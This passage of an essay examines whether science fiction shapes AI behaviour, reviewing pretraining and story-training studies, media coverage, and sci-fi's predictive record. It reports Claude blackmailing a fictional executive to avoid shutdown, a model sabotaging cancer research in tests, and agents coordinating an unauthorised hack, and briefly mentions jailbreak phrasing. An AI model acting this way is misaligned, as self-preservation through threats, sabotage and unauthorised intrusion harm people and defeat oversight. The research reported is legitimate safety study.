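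Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the runs. Their error bars cover changes in the wording and order of the questions, but not how much a second model trained in the same way might differ. This omission matters for the rise from 45% to 51%, though hardly for the much larger fall from 45% to 9%. The researchers also couldn't explain why the third model became much less misaligned early in the last phase of pretraining, while it was still receiving misaligned examples.

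The models were also too small for realistic tests in which an AI uses tools and carries out a plan. The experiment instead measured which of two described actions a model picks, and a larger system that picks the right description may still act differently when carrying out a task.

### *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion

Tice and colleagues also tried training on stories alone. For one collection, they inserted a kind and reliable AI into out-of-copyright novels, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, an AI companion. A second collection had nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special symbol with no previous meaning. Training on either collection worked much worse than training on the documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, although the rewritten fiction alone came to about 880 million tokens.

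When the researchers told the model to act as the character whose name is a symbol, it made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The stories may have taught it how that character behaves without changing its predictions about how an AI assistant behaves. But the researchers had also filtered this model's other training data, which by itself reduces misaligned choices.

They offer several possible reasons for the failure. Most of a novel describes scenery, plot and other characters, so little of it is about the AI. The stories also took place in gentle settings, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson about loyalty on a raft to a question about designing its successor. Alternatively, the other documents may have done better mainly because they resembled the test.

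The stories in this study all depicted well-behaved machines. No model was trained on published science fiction about dangerous ones, so the study can't show how training on *2001* or *The Terminator* affects a model.

### Why Claude blackmailed an imaginary executive

In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge. The messages revealed that someone planned to shut the AI down and that an executive was having an affair. Claude often threatened to expose the affair unless the shutdown was called off (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Maybe me too’*). The much-quoted rate of 96% comes from one version of this scenario and does not measure how often Claude does such things in ordinary use. Models from several other companies also resorted to blackmail.

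Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who later said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The test was thus a short piece of fiction written partly for its effect on an audience.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up, considered three explanations. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded this sort of behaviour when it trained Claude to be helpful and harmless. The behaviour might have spread from other parts of post-training, such as those meant to make the model more capable. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

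They think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the blackmail test the model was operating an email system on its own. Further post-training also made their experimental models better behaved, which would be surprising if post-training had caused the problem.

The AI's name also affected its behaviour. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it did so much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had tied good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that under another name the model relied more on its general picture of AIs.

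They bring in fiction only at this point, writing that the model "most likely" learned its picture of AIs from science fiction stories. They report no experiment that tests this claim. Changing the name could have had the same effect if the picture had come from safety papers or newspaper articles instead.

### Stories as a treatment

Kutasov and colleagues then tried training on 14 million tokens of new stories, roughly the length of a hundred novels. A language model wrote the stories after being given Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. The stories were plainly fictional and weren't about blackmail, but a model trained on them did significantly better on the company's tests.

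A larger experiment combined stories with other documents about the constitution, such as imitation blog posts and podcast transcripts. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 of the stories had characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

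Kutasov and colleagues think stories help because a narrator can explain a character's reasons as well as describe its actions. But they admit that they don't know what the stories need to contain, and that any collection of stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

Even if training on stories improves a model's behaviour, that doesn't show what caused the bad behaviour. In the first experiment, the comparison model wasn't trained on the stories or on any other text in their place, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra training text rather than from the good behaviour in it. The stories might also have worked by teaching the model the constitution, regardless of what it had absorbed from science fiction.

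Training without stories also worked very well. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and gets a thoughtful answer. Its average rate of misalignment on three tests, including the blackmail test, fell from 22% to about 1%. Training on ten times as much text in which an AI resists temptations very like those in the tests reduced the rate only to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the AI's answers to include more ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Giving reasons seems to have mattered more than whether the text was fiction or conversation.

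Someone could test whether science fiction was the cause by training one model without published science fiction but with all the safety research and journalism, and another with the science fiction but without the research and journalism. Neither Anthropic nor Tice and colleagues did this.

### Whether the effect lasts

As of October 2026, no independent team is known to have repeated either study. The nearest thing to a follow-up is *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026). Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried to teach compassion for animals to Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on nearly 3,000 invented documents that associate AI with concern for animal welfare. It scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers.

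The advantage Brazilek and Tidmarsh found disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the benefit of aligned examples survived more than two million post-training conversations, and the improvements Kutasov and colleagues found also lasted through further training. The amount of text may explain the difference, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens and Tice and colleagues used billions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used mostly imitation reports from institutions, so their result provides little evidence about whether a lesson from a story would last longer.

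### "So it was Yud's fault?"

When Anthropic announced its findings on X in May 2026, it wrote that it believed the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Many journalists reported this opinion about a broad category of text as a finding about fiction.

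The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) said the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction. A TechCrunch headline, repeated in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, was nearly as definite. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) was more cautious, making clear that the claim was Anthropic's and quoting the words "most likely" in the article.

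IFLScience blamed "science fiction writers". Those writers had not offered their work as training material. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors over pirated copies of their books.

On 3 October 2026, Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause. The corrected version says that Anthropic preferred one hypothesis among several and had not isolated novels or online writers as the source. It adds that the research gives no factual basis for holding novelists responsible.

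Elon Musk jokingly blamed Eliezer Yudkowsky instead. "So it was Yud's fault?" he wrote on X, and then added, "Maybe me too." The joke fits the evidence at least as well as the headlines did. Yudkowsky has written about dangerous AI for decades, mostly in nonfiction, and the one commercial model known to have adopted a character from its training data probably learned it from a safety experiment.

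A science fiction writer who commented on the article in Transformer rejected the idea. The writer argued that an AI with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it if it is turned off, so real machines might resist being switched off for the same reason machines in stories do. In the writer's view, removing the stories would change nothing, because a clever enough system would work this out for itself.

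That may be true of very capable systems, but it doesn't explain the results so far. Being shut down would frustrate an AI's plans whatever it was called, yet Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under other names. The small models in the study by Tice and colleagues made different choices in the same situations after training on different text. The commenter also argued that nobody can know how to be good without knowing how to be bad. The third model's low score after post-training gives that point some support.

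### Whether writers should stop

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues that novelists and safety researchers have no duty to avoid writing about dangerous AI, even if such stories make AI more dangerous. It says one more story adds very little to the thousands that already exist, and does more good by making people think about the future of AI. If these stories turned out to have a serious effect, AI companies could remove the relevant text from their training data, which would be far easier than persuading everyone not to write it.

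Companies could also label stories about harmful AI as bad examples during training, so that a model learns from them without imitating them. Or they could add many stories about helpful AIs to the training data. Transformer reports that one organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore this second approach through an "AI fiction publishing house".

The amount of text involved suggests that a single story hardly matters. A typical novel has perhaps 130,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added more than 5 billion tokens of misaligned examples, equivalent to about 40,000 novels, and moved a small model only from 45% to 51% when they spread the examples through its training. The sixteen novels by Pohl, Scalzi and MacLeod would total about 2 million tokens. But *The Terminator* probably accounts for much more training data than its script alone, because people have spent forty years summarising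 it, quoting it and joking about it online.

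## How well science fiction has predicted

A language model learns from a story about AI whether or not anything in the story has come true. People who recommend science fiction as a guide to the future usually care a lot about its accuracy, and they tend to support their case with a list of its correct predictions.

### Why a list of hits proves little

Murray Leinster's story "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), which has networked home computers, something like a search engine, and an AI that emerges by accident, is an obvious candidate for a list of successful predictions. But as a commenter points out in the forum discussion *Futurism's Track Record*, magazines printed so much pulp science fiction, of so many kinds, that some story will fit almost any invention. Suppose they printed 10,000 stories with five imaginary devices in each, and one device in a thousand matched a later invention by luck.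 Anyone who searched the magazines would find fifty successes, even if no writer had any foresight.

Failed predictions are easier to forget than successful ones. In his story "Everest", Asimov predicted that no one would ever climb the mountain. According to the Big Issue, the story came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit. Asimov recounted the mistake at his own expense and said he had no gift for prophecy.

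Vague claims are another problem. In 1993 Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. By 2023 companies were selling chatbots built on large language models. People who agree about everything that had happened by then can still disagree about whether Vinge was right, depending on whether they think such models will lead to superhuman intelligence.

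To score an author's predictions fairly, someone has to collect them before checking how they turned out, and count the failures too. Each prediction needs a date and a clear description of what would count as failure. The scorer also has to consider how hard each prediction was, because easy ones, such as that nobody will travel through time next year, would inflate the score. Novels seldom meet these conditions. Many give no dates, and a novelist may include a starship for the plot without expecting anybody to build one.

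### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, had asked for the work. He had argued that AI could make this century the most important for humanity, and critics replied that nobody can forecast so far ahead. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted to check this objection against the records of people who had thought about future technology but were famous for something other than being right.

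Arb gathered 475 files of the three men's books, essays and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction. Its staff searched the files for predictions, partly with software, and hired contractors to help score them. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The work took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers $5 for each entry they persuaded it to change.

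The table covers predictions for at least thirty years ahead. The percentages exclude ambiguous cases and near misses, and "hard" means a difficulty of 4 or 5.

| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct | Hard predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

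In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also thought that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by then. But he expected much ground transport to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that people could reach friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were, but he also imagined huge factories, perhaps before 2000, using fusion power to extract metals from the sea. Heinlein predicted in one place that the common cold would still have no cure, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

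Karnofsky found Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and judged the overall record "fine". He admits that there is no benchmark for a good score. Asimov's best score is five out of six, for hard predictions about technology with a definite date. That is a very small sample, and someone with an even chance on each prediction would get at least five right about 11% of the time.

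Arb never used fiction as a source, so the scores are some evidence of whether science fiction writers can forecast when they try to, but not of how often their stories come true. Asimov's 44%, for example, includes his phone prediction but not the robots in his stories.

### Stricter marking

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much gloomier view by grading the predictions of futurists, who are known for predicting the future in nonfiction. He took the names from a list on Wikipedia. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%, on a list that one of his business associates had cited as showing 86% accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Others made predictions too vague to grade. Luu thinks futurists keep their reputations by claiming credit for anything that resembles a prediction and by counting only their hits, since somebody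 who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes.

Luu also thinks Karnofsky was too generous to the novelists because he left near misses out of the percentages instead of counting them as wrong. If all the near misses and ambiguous cases counted as wrong, Asimov would fall to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Luu would be less harsh, since he would still leave out the truly ambiguous cases. He finds that the three novelists did significantly better than the futurists even when near misses count as wrong.

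But the comparison is imperfect, because Luu would have refused to mark many of the predictions that Arb counted as right. One is a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, which no outcome could have proved false. A forum reply, *dan luu on futurist predictions*, disagrees with how Luu evaluates track records. The right standard depends partly on what the score is for. An investor needs to know whether a prediction was reliable as written, whereas someone deciding whether AI deserves attention might only need to know whether the author was roughly right.

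Karnofsky settles for this weaker use. He argues that forecasts about advanced AI would still justify taking the subject seriously if they were only as good as Asimov's, or even Heinlein's, and that today's forecasters work much harder than the novelists did. Luu answers that hard work doesn't help if the result depends on one guessed number, and that one of the main forecasts Karnofsky relies on depends heavily on a guess about how cheap computing will become.

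Luu's explanation of who predicts well is more useful for judging fiction than the percentages. The people with good records, such as Microsoft's leaders in the early 1990s, knew their subject in detail. Those with poor records applied one or two big ideas to everything. Novelists often build a world by applying one big idea throughout, which makes the book coherent but resembles what the poor forecasters did.

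### Testing the three series

Pohl, Scalzi and MacLeod weren't claiming that their plots would happen, and much of what they describe is set well after 2026, so an invention that hasn't appeared yet may still appear on time. But a novel can also assume that one technology will come before another, or that people will build a technology in a certain way, and events can contradict these assumptions long before the date of the story.

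Pohl's picture of AI as readable code has been wrong so far. Essie writes Albert much as a programmer writes any other software, but the behaviour of a modern language model comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Its developers can inspect every number but can't work out from them what the model will do in a new situation, although researchers have linked some patterns inside models to particular concepts.

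There is no reliable override phrase either. Users sometimes find wording that makes a chatbot drop its restrictions, which is a little like Broadhead's borrowed password, but nobody built these phrases in on purpose, and they often stop working when the company updates the model. Anyone who controls the computers can still turn them off, though with a switch like Fredric Brown's rather than a password like Pohl's.

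### Uploading and machine intelligence

The assumption that uploading would come before or alongside machine intelligence also looks wrong. Scalzi's army can move a mind between bodies but has no machine smarter than its owner. In MacLeod's novels, uploading and artificial minds arrive within a few decades of each other. Pohl came closest to the real order, because his AI therapist, Sigfrid, is treating patients before humans learn to store the minds of the dying.

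AI systems can now do some work that takes skilled people many hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by timing human experts on software tasks and estimating how long a task can be before an AI system fails half the time. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. AI systems can't necessarily do other jobs of the same length, because the tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and the systems do worse on messier work.

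Nobody has come close to uploading a person. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no method can yet record every signal from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, reproduce some of its behaviours.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning its head and eating. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, examined how much of this came from a real brain. Researchers have mapped all 139,255 neurons of an adult female fly and about 50 million connections between them. The map shows which neurons touch and how often, but not how strong each signal is or how learning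 changes it. To simulate the brain from the map, a team at Berkeley had to make assumptions about the rest, such as giving every neuron the same threshold for firing. When the researchers tested the model's predictions on living flies, some but not all were right.

These gaps would matter even more for an uploaded person. Broadhead wakes up in the machine with his memories, and memories probably depend on connections that learning has strengthened or weakened. A simulation built from a wiring map, with the same settings for every neuron, might eat when it tasted sugar, but it would not have his memories.

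Even optimists expect human uploading to come well after today's AI. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* says mapping a mouse brain could take about five years and cost $100 million, compared with a 2023 estimate of up to 17 years and billions of dollars. Its author thinks a human brain will probably run on a computer within a few decades, but not in the next few years. The author once hoped that emulated brains could help give AI human values, but is now less sure because AI is developing so quickly.

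No stored minds exist, so we don't know whether they would think faster than living people, as Broadhead does. Researchers have used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. They built the model from general databases, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

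The Fugaku supercomputer can perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, the lowest of the 2008 estimates, Fugaku could run a person about 400 times faster than real time. At the highest estimate, 10⁴³, it would need about 800 million billion years to simulate one second of thought. The speed of an uploaded mind therefore depends on how much detail the simulation needs. METR finds that AI systems, which were never human, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because the systems take fewer steps.

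### Implants as standard equipment

Scalzi assumed that every soldier would have a computer in the head. This could still happen, but there is little sign of it yet. Only small numbers of patients have brain implants, and no army issues them to healthy recruits.

Medical implants can take decades to spread. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, would be widely used by 2019. Luu counts this as one of Kurzweil's few successes, but a dull one, since the number of implants rose slowly and steadily. Dixon made a bolder forecast that many people would carry identity chips under their skin by 2010, but he was wrong.

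Phones now do much of what the BrainPal does, without surgery. They can translate languages, send silent messages and play old cartoons, and their owners can replace them every few years. Asimov's 1964 remark about reading documents on a phone was closer to what happened than Scalzi's 2005 novel, although Scalzi needed a device his soldiers could use while holding a rifle. The case for an implant now depends on whether it can do something a phone can't, such as responding directly to signals in the brain.

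### Unplanned minds and an international police force

In Ken MacLeod's *The Star Fraction*, a mind emerges by accident from financial software. So far, this has been wrong about where artificial minds come from. Companies built the most capable systems of 2026 deliberately, using expensive chips and large data centres. Real inspectors could therefore start with the companies that buy the most chips, while the inspectors in the novel had nowhere in particular to look.

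Systems built on purpose can still do things together that nobody planned. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This partly supports MacLeod's expectation that many programs interacting would produce surprises, though it doesn't show that a new mind had formed.

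As of 2026, no armed international force polices AI the way MacLeod's US/UN does. His novel is set around the middle of the century, so such a force could still appear by then. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it leaves enforcement largely to the countries that join and excludes national defence. The EU can fine companies that break its AI Act, but neither the Act nor the treaty gives anyone the power to attack a laboratory.

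MacLeod made his police force plausible by letting one alliance, the US/UN, dominate the world. The United States and China now lead in AI, and neither has agreed to let a foreign force shut down its laboratories. A similar force would need either the consent of both countries or the power to overrule them.

None of the six assumptions has clearly come true, but it would be easy to choose six that look better. Sigfrid could stand for the chatbots people now use as therapists. Albert knows far more than his owner and states truths and errors with equal confidence, much as a language model does. The Gateway Corporation sends out ships it doesn't understand and records what comes back, which resembles a good deal of AI research.

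Lists of successful predictions are full of resemblances like these, and some hold for the wrong reason. Luu credits Dixon with predicting that people working at home would back up their files online, but notes that Dixon argued from the number of floppy disks a local copy would need. Albert is wrong about the Heechee because he has too little evidence, whereas language models can be confidently wrong about facts in any encyclopedia because they learn to predict likely text, which can be false.

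### What the novels left out

The most important thing missing from all three series is a mind trained on human writing. Pohl's novels divide artificial minds into programs like Albert, which somebody wrote, and stored people like Broadhead, whose brain a machine copied. A language model fits neither description, because it learned to produce its answers from the words of millions of people, including what novelists wrote about machines.

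This route produced an odd mixture of abilities. Real systems learned to talk fluently before they could reliably do simple arithmetic, and METR still describes their abilities as uneven compared with people's. Pohl's Albert can talk charmingly and also do physics, and the novels give little reason to expect one without the other. A reader might reasonably have taken good conversation as a sign that a system was competent at other things too.

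Pohl also wrongly predicted which machines people wouldn't understand. His humans can't explain the Heechee ships, but Essie understands the programs she writes. Like the Gateway prospectors, the people who build today's AI can't explain how their machines work, even though they made them.

A reader looking hard for a prediction could still find one in *Frankenstein*, where Mary Shelley's creature learns to speak by listening to a family through a gap in a wall and then educates himself by reading Milton, Plutarch and Goethe.

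## The case against reasoning from fiction, and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to reasoning from fiction applies when events have not yet shown which of a story's guesses were lucky. Someone reading *Frankenstein* in 1818, for example, could not have known which parts would look prescient two centuries later.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong, a forum he founded. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argues that a story can distort people's reasoning even if they believe none of it.

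One objection to reasoning from fiction is that stories don't give probabilities. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, but a novelist has to pick one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A whole novel like this would be unreadable, but without the probabilities, readers can't tell whether an author thought an event nearly certain or just more interesting than the alternatives.

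Stories also combine many details, which people then refer to by a short name. "The Matrix" stands for a war that machines win, a decision to keep the losers alive, capsules to hold them and a simulated city to occupy their minds. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is therefore asking at least four questions at once.

The third problem is that a story brings one possibility to mind before anyone has a reason to consider it. Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed to justify considering a possibility in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. He calls the *Matrix* scenario a 100-bit proposition, so the odds against it start at about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, to 1. After 98 bits of evidence for it, the odds in favour would be 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Five more bits would multiply those odds by 32, to 8 to 1, or about 89%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore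 needed just to make the scenario worth considering, and anyone who begins by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has skipped the step of finding that evidence.

The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, and it fits the capsules better than the general idea of machines overpowering people, because many of the bits are needed for details the film-makers added. Good's argument about machines that design better machines gives some reason, independent of any film, to consider the general idea.

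Finally, a story can set the terms of debate. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.* He compares this to asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. People who start from *The Matrix* ask who will win the war, and are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind engineers could build or how much the outcome depends on the design of the first one.

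Later evidence has weakened one part of Yudkowsky's essay. He says that glimpsing a single word can strongly influence people's estimates of probability, and infers that a two-hour film must do much more damage. Psychologists have since failed to replicate several famous experiments of this kind, and reminding people of films about killer robots had no significant effect on Young and Carpenter's sample as a whole. But the rest of his argument doesn't need this claim, since people can deliberately adopt a film's questions.

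### The medical history of Tunç Blumenthal

Yudkowsky argues that people who saw the *Terminator* films cite the films' nuclear war as a historical case that might repeat itself here, as if they had watched it happen on another planet. He concludes that they don't treat the films as prophecy, because they didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the war.

Yudkowsky caught himself reasoning from fiction too. During a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone argued that Vinge didn't expect brain–computer links to increase intelligence much, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that he was using a fictional character's injuries to argue about real technology.

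He could have said that Vinge chose to depict Tunç as crippled, which would have been true but weak evidence of what Vinge expected. Suppose a novelist who expects little from implants would write such a character 60% of the time, while one who expects a great deal might still do so 50% of the time, because an almost all-powerful character can ruin a plot. Reading about Tunç would then shift the odds toward low expectations by a factor of 1.2, or about a quarter of a bit. This would be evidence only about Vinge's opinion, and people would still need to ask how much he knew about implants.

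Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the Borg, the cold, half-mechanical villains of *Star Trek*. Someone who has seen three zebras can reasonably expect the fourth to resemble them, but a viewer may generalize in the same way from three fictional Borg and expect real people with brain implants to be cold. A reader of Scalzi might instead expect cheerful soldiers who swear at their implants. Neither expectation comes from observing real people, and patients with implants would be a better source of evidence about how the devices affect personality.

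### The price of detail

A plot may need ten things to happen. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Even at 90% each, it is only about 35%.

Events in a carefully written scenario usually depend on one another, which makes the whole scenario more probable than it would be if they were independent. If the first of ten events has a 70% chance, and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is about 27%. But the whole scenario cannot be more probable than its least probable event.

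People often judge a scenario more probable when it includes more detail, although each added condition can only lower its probability. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) discusses an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran on professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher estimates. The invasion supplies a cause for the break in relations, which makes the break easier to imagine.

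This arithmetic counts against particular stories, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Rejecting *The Terminator* as too specific addresses only one possible disaster. If there were a hundred, each with a 0.3% chance, and no two could happen together, the chance that one of them would happen would be 30%.

### What makes a good plot

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called the tendency to think a scenario more likely because it would make a good plot "good-story bias". He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an invasion, but less fun to watch.

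To correct for the bias, Bostrom suggested that people should give more weight to boring scenarios, which might raise their overall estimate of existential risk. A film about hostile machines needs survivors who can fight back. It also needs a decisive moment, so film-makers have little use for a future in which people lose control through thousands of sensible business decisions.

Hanson found other biases in a writing manual by a University of Oklahoma teacher, who warned students never to put real people in their stories because real people are dull. Hanson's *Biases Of Fiction* argues from this that characters have clearer motives than real people and fight harder for what they want, and that in fiction their plans matter more than chance or large social forces. Hanson had made much the same complaint about MacLeod's novels. These habits make HAL easier to write about than a misaligned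 system that does harm because somebody chose a bad test for it.

The plot also limits how powerful a fictional technology can be. The physicist and novelist John Cramer pointed out in 1990 that too powerful an invention spoils the suspense, and that authors face the same difficulty Vinge had with superhuman characters. This may help explain why Scalzi's soldiers have no machine smarter than they are.

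Some of science fiction's errors have nothing to do with suspense. In Locus, a magazine about science fiction, the critic Gary Westfahl describes one such error, the assumption that people drop old methods as soon as a better one appears. In Hugo Gernsback's *Ralph 124C 41+* (1925), a machine that records thoughts has "entirely superseded the pen and pencil", although Ralph signs an autograph earlier in the book. Yudkowsky was probably right that correcting for a story's known biases isn't enough, because people don't know all of a story's biases.

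### Insight without evidence

In *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, accepted that fiction provides little evidence but argued that it can still provide insight. People overlook possibilities, and a novelist can point them out. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from a novel, having already considered every possibility and its consequences.

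Dai says one 1992 work of fiction gave him several insights that greatly influenced his life, including one about computer security as a defence against superintelligent machines. A commenter disagreed and imagined a superintelligent computer sent back to the 1940s, when it would have no other computers to hack. It would tell government scientists that it had come to help win the war, design brilliant weapons for them and use their trust to gain power.

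The exchange shows both the use and the danger of reasoning from fiction. The first story raised the question of whether secure computers would stop a machine that can persuade people, which readers could examine on its merits. The commenter answered with another story, in which the scientists believe whatever the machine tells them because the commenter decided they would.

Another commenter once thought that George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* gave him "an amazingly useful new perspective", but later decided it had made him too paranoid. A misleading story can feel just as illuminating as a useful one, so readers have to test the idea against something outside the book.

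Some of Dai's readers thought people shouldn't need fiction for this purpose at all. One argued that in a sane world, serious analysis would supply the possibilities, and contrasted *The Terminator* with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them, including people. The maximiser is also invented, but it has almost no plot to distract from the one point philosophers use it to make, that a machine can be dangerous without hating anybody.

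*Learning from counterfactuals* (2020) describes another benefit. Its author learned from fiction that it is all right to pause and think, and says that reacting to imaginary catastrophes still informs their decisions. Stories may let people rehearse how they would behave in a crisis, but people could also rehearse the wrong thing. For example, films in which a brave individual defeats the machine are poor preparation for writing safety regulations.

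### Stories in public decisions

Governments must make decisions about technologies that don't exist yet, and planners often extend current trends a few years. In *Science fiction scenarios and public engagement with science* (2010), Clark Miller and Ira Bennett argue that science fiction can help because its writers change several major things at once. They hope this will wake people from "technological somnambulism", the habit of letting technology change society without noticing that anyone has a choice.

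Each extra change also makes a scenario less probable, so the method is better for finding out what people would want to prevent than for predicting what will happen.

Sarah Dillon, who interviewed AI researchers about their reading, and Claire Craig, a former British government science adviser, argue more broadly in *Storylistening* (2021) that officials should gather and weigh stories alongside statistics and scientific advice. They say stories can offer new points of view, reveal what holds a group together, serve as models of how something works and help people anticipate the future.

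Much of this is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because the evidence is about people. If voters keep mentioning *The Terminator*, an official who has to explain an AI policy needs to know that, and can use the information without knowing anything about killer robots. Using stories as models is harder to defend. Climate scientists can test a model by running it on past decades and comparing the result with measured temperatures, but nobody can test a novel like *The Cassini Division* this way.

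Hanson proposed a partial remedy in *Overcoming Fiction*. Storytellers use beauty, wit and camera angles to win sympathy for one side, so he would like to see films that show the same events with the sympathies reversed, such as *E.T.* with the lovable alien as a scout for an invasion. *The Cassini Division* would be a good candidate. If one of the minds on Jupiter that had kept the peace told the story, readers would probably find Ellen's strike much harder to excuse, but they still wouldn't learn whether real uploaded minds would keep a treaty.

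### How a thought experiment differs

Philosophers and physicists also argue from invented events. Galileo supposed that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, then imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Both can't be true, so Galileo could reject the assumption without doing an experiment.

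The philosopher John Norton argues that thought experiments are ordinary arguments with picturesque details, which a reader can remove without weakening the argument. James Robert Brown disagrees and thinks a few let people grasp a law of nature directly. Norton's view suggests that readers can test the reasoning in a work of fiction by writing it down without the characters and checking whether it still works.

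The point about familiar conversation in Pohl's scene with Henrietta holds whether or not Henrietta existed, but Ellen's apparent vindication in *The Cassini Division* depends on MacLeod's plot, so it doesn't show that she would be right outside the novel. Grba (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Insidious Imaginaries*, allowing that fictional AI can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid forecasts.

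A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Making History Available* suggested that a thoroughly worked-out story is at least evidence that an idea is coherent. It is weak evidence, because a story can read smoothly despite a contradiction. In Scalzi's *The Ghost Brigades*, for example, Boutin leaves behind a recording of his consciousness, which a doctor in *Old Man's War* had said was impossible.

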